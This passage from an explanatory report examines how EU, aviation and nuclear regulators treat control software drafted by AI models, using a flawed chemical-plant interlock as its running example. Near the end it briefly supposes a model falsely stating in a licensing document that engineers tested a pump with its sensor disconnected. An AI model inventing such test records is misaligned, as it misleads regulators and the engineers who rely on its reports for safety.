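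The best argument for treating a coding model as a safety component comes from the draft's rule about dangerous failures. In the draft's example, AI that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. One might say the same of a coding model whose mistake could release chlorine. The comparison is weak because the boiler's AI acts while the gas is burning, whereas engineers have a chance to find the coding model's mistake before the PLC starts.

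If an agent keeps rewriting the PLC's program while the waterworks is running, and nobody checks its changes before they take effect, the agent is in practice part of the control system. A regulator would then have good reason to call it a safety component. The water company might also become its legal provider, because the Act places a provider's duties on anyone who repurposes a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use.

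The finished interlock is probably not an AI system. Osborne Clarke's text defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and a fixed program that compares a chlorine reading with a limit does not infer how to generate its output. A lawyer could object that the Act's preamble excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons", and that a model defined these. But the preamble can only help to interpret the definition, and it would be odd if two identical programs had different legal status because an engineer wrote one and a model wrote the other.

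This gap in the AI Act matters less than it seems, because many high-risk duties concern problems that a 20-line interlock doesn't have, such as biased training data and unpredictable behaviour in use. The interlock needs a hazard analysis and tests with a broken sensor, so it matters more whether another law requires those.

### Which laws cover the finished program?

Three EU laws can apply to AI-written control software. None of them depends on who or what wrote it.

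| Law | What it covers | Who is responsible | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines, including their software | Manufacturer, including a company that builds a machine for its own use | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of hardware and software on sale | Mainly the manufacturer | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
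| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | Mainly the manufacturer | Products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026 |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring the checks the interlock needs. A manufacturer must assess the machine's hazards and design its controls so that faults and errors in their logic don't create dangerous situations. For the gripper program that lifts a part too early, the manufacturer would have to consider what happens when the gripper is slow. Software that performs a safety function can count as a safety component under this law even if it contains no AI. The machine must also record each version of safety software loaded onto it and keep each record for five years, which would help investigators if an agent changed the code often.

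The regulation's special rules for AI concern models inside machines. Some safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour need an independent assessment. A fixed program doesn't change its own behaviour, so it would not need this assessment just because an AI wrote it. The Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and required the European Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. These will apply to AI systems, not to ordinary programs that an AI wrote.

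The fertiliser reactor may not count as a machine, since it is a tank with valves rather than a robot or a press. If the site stores enough dangerous chemicals, the EU's Seveso III Directive applies instead. It requires the operator to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and to be able to prove this to the authorities. An inspector could ask the operator for evidence that the acid valve will close, and the fact that an AI model wrote the control software would not be enough.

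The Cyber Resilience Act deals with attacks more than accidents. A company that sells a PLC or its software in the EU will have to assess security risks, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and keep a software bill of materials. It must already report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. If a model copied an insecure routine into the product, the manufacturer would be responsible for it. But the law applies to products supplied to others, so it would not cover an interlock that the plant wrote for itself. It also would not clearly cover the broken-cable flaw, unless an attacker could exploit it.

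The Product Liability Directive applies after an accident, for example if the tank overflows and the acid injures a neighbour. The neighbour must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that anyone was careless. The directive treats software as a product, so a control company that sold the interlock could not escape liability by showing that it had chosen a respected model and reviewed the code carefully. The company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a tester could have found this one by unplugging a cable.

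Writing the interlock in-house might not protect the plant, because a company that makes a product for its own use is also a manufacturer under the directive. The neighbour could try to sue the model's developer too, since the preamble names providers of AI systems as manufacturers. That claim would be harder to win, because the neighbour would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the developer would reply that it sells a drafting tool whose output engineers are supposed to check.

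It can be hard for an injured person to prove a defect in complicated software. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A plant or supplier that kept no record of its tests would therefore be in a weak position.

The directive gives victims of deepfakes much less protection. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not invasion of privacy by itself, and the victim would still have to show that a product defect caused the harm.

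### What security agencies ask of vendors and plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is advice, not law. Its warning against letting language models make safety decisions applies to the operation of equipment, not to engineers using a model to draft code.

Most of the advice concerns AI that vendors build into industrial products. CISA tells buyers to demand:

- a contract that describes every AI feature, and a software bill of materials
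- details of where the models run and who supplies them
- a warning if the vendor learns that its AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action
- limits on the vendor's use of plant data for training
- products that can work without a constant internet connection
- a way for the operator to switch AI features off

A vendor could meet all these demands without mentioning that AI wrote the ordinary code inside its controller. A plant operator who wants to know has to ask separately, and asking is only useful if it covers how the vendor checked that code.

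CISA recommends that plant operators first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they still want AI, CISA advises them to try it on test equipment where possible and make sure the process can fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Sending data out to the AI is safer than giving the AI permanent access to the control network. NSA (2025), summarising the same guidance, also asks for a person to take part in critical decisions.

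That person needs practice, since the guidance warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run a plant by hand. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Such checks would also help with the flawed interlock, because an operator who looked at the tank's sight glass would see the acid rising while the program still used a level of 60%.

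### Aviation

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software meets their rules. The company applying for certification has to produce the evidence. If it uses a language model to write flight code, it has to check the output or qualify the tool, as described earlier.

Regulators' newer work on AI mostly concerns models that run in service. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A later proposal will adapt the standards to specific areas of aviation.

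None of the rules that Ryan describes is about AI that writes ordinary flight software. Xcert AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference, helps engineers work through certification requirements. Being a finalist is not regulatory approval, and an engineer who used the tool would still need to confirm that there was evidence for each requirement.

In the United States, the FAA's main statement on AI is a roadmap from July 2024. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before use from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. The distinction helps more with certifying an embedded model than with checking generated code, which is always final before use.

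### Nuclear power

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has a long-standing approach to safety software that could work well for AI-written code. ONR asks for two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means the developers followed good standards from the specification to the final tests. "Independent confidence-building" means people outside the development team have thoroughly examined and tested the finished software.

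A language model would weaken the case for production excellence, because nobody can fully explain why it wrote a particular line. ONR's principles allow for weaknesses in the production process if the developer compensates for them, for example with extra analysis of the code. For a short program, a proof and simulator tests might be enough. But the independent examination is meant to add to the confidence that a good development process provides, so a company could not let a model write everything and rely on the examiners to find the mistakes.

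In September 2024, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators suggest judging each use by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. This approach mainly helps with embedded models. For example, an AI that sorts maintenance reports needs much less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor's cooling, even if both use the same model.

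The nuclear industry is starting to use AI to prepare documents. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to help assemble the engineering and safety reports that companies need for nuclear permits and licences. The AI compiles existing material and people check the result. It is not supposed to perform the safety analysis itself.

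American nuclear rules already require applicants to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission information that is complete and accurate in every important respect. An applicant would break that rule if it submitted a model's false statement that engineers had tested a pump with its sensor disconnected, even though no employee made up the test.
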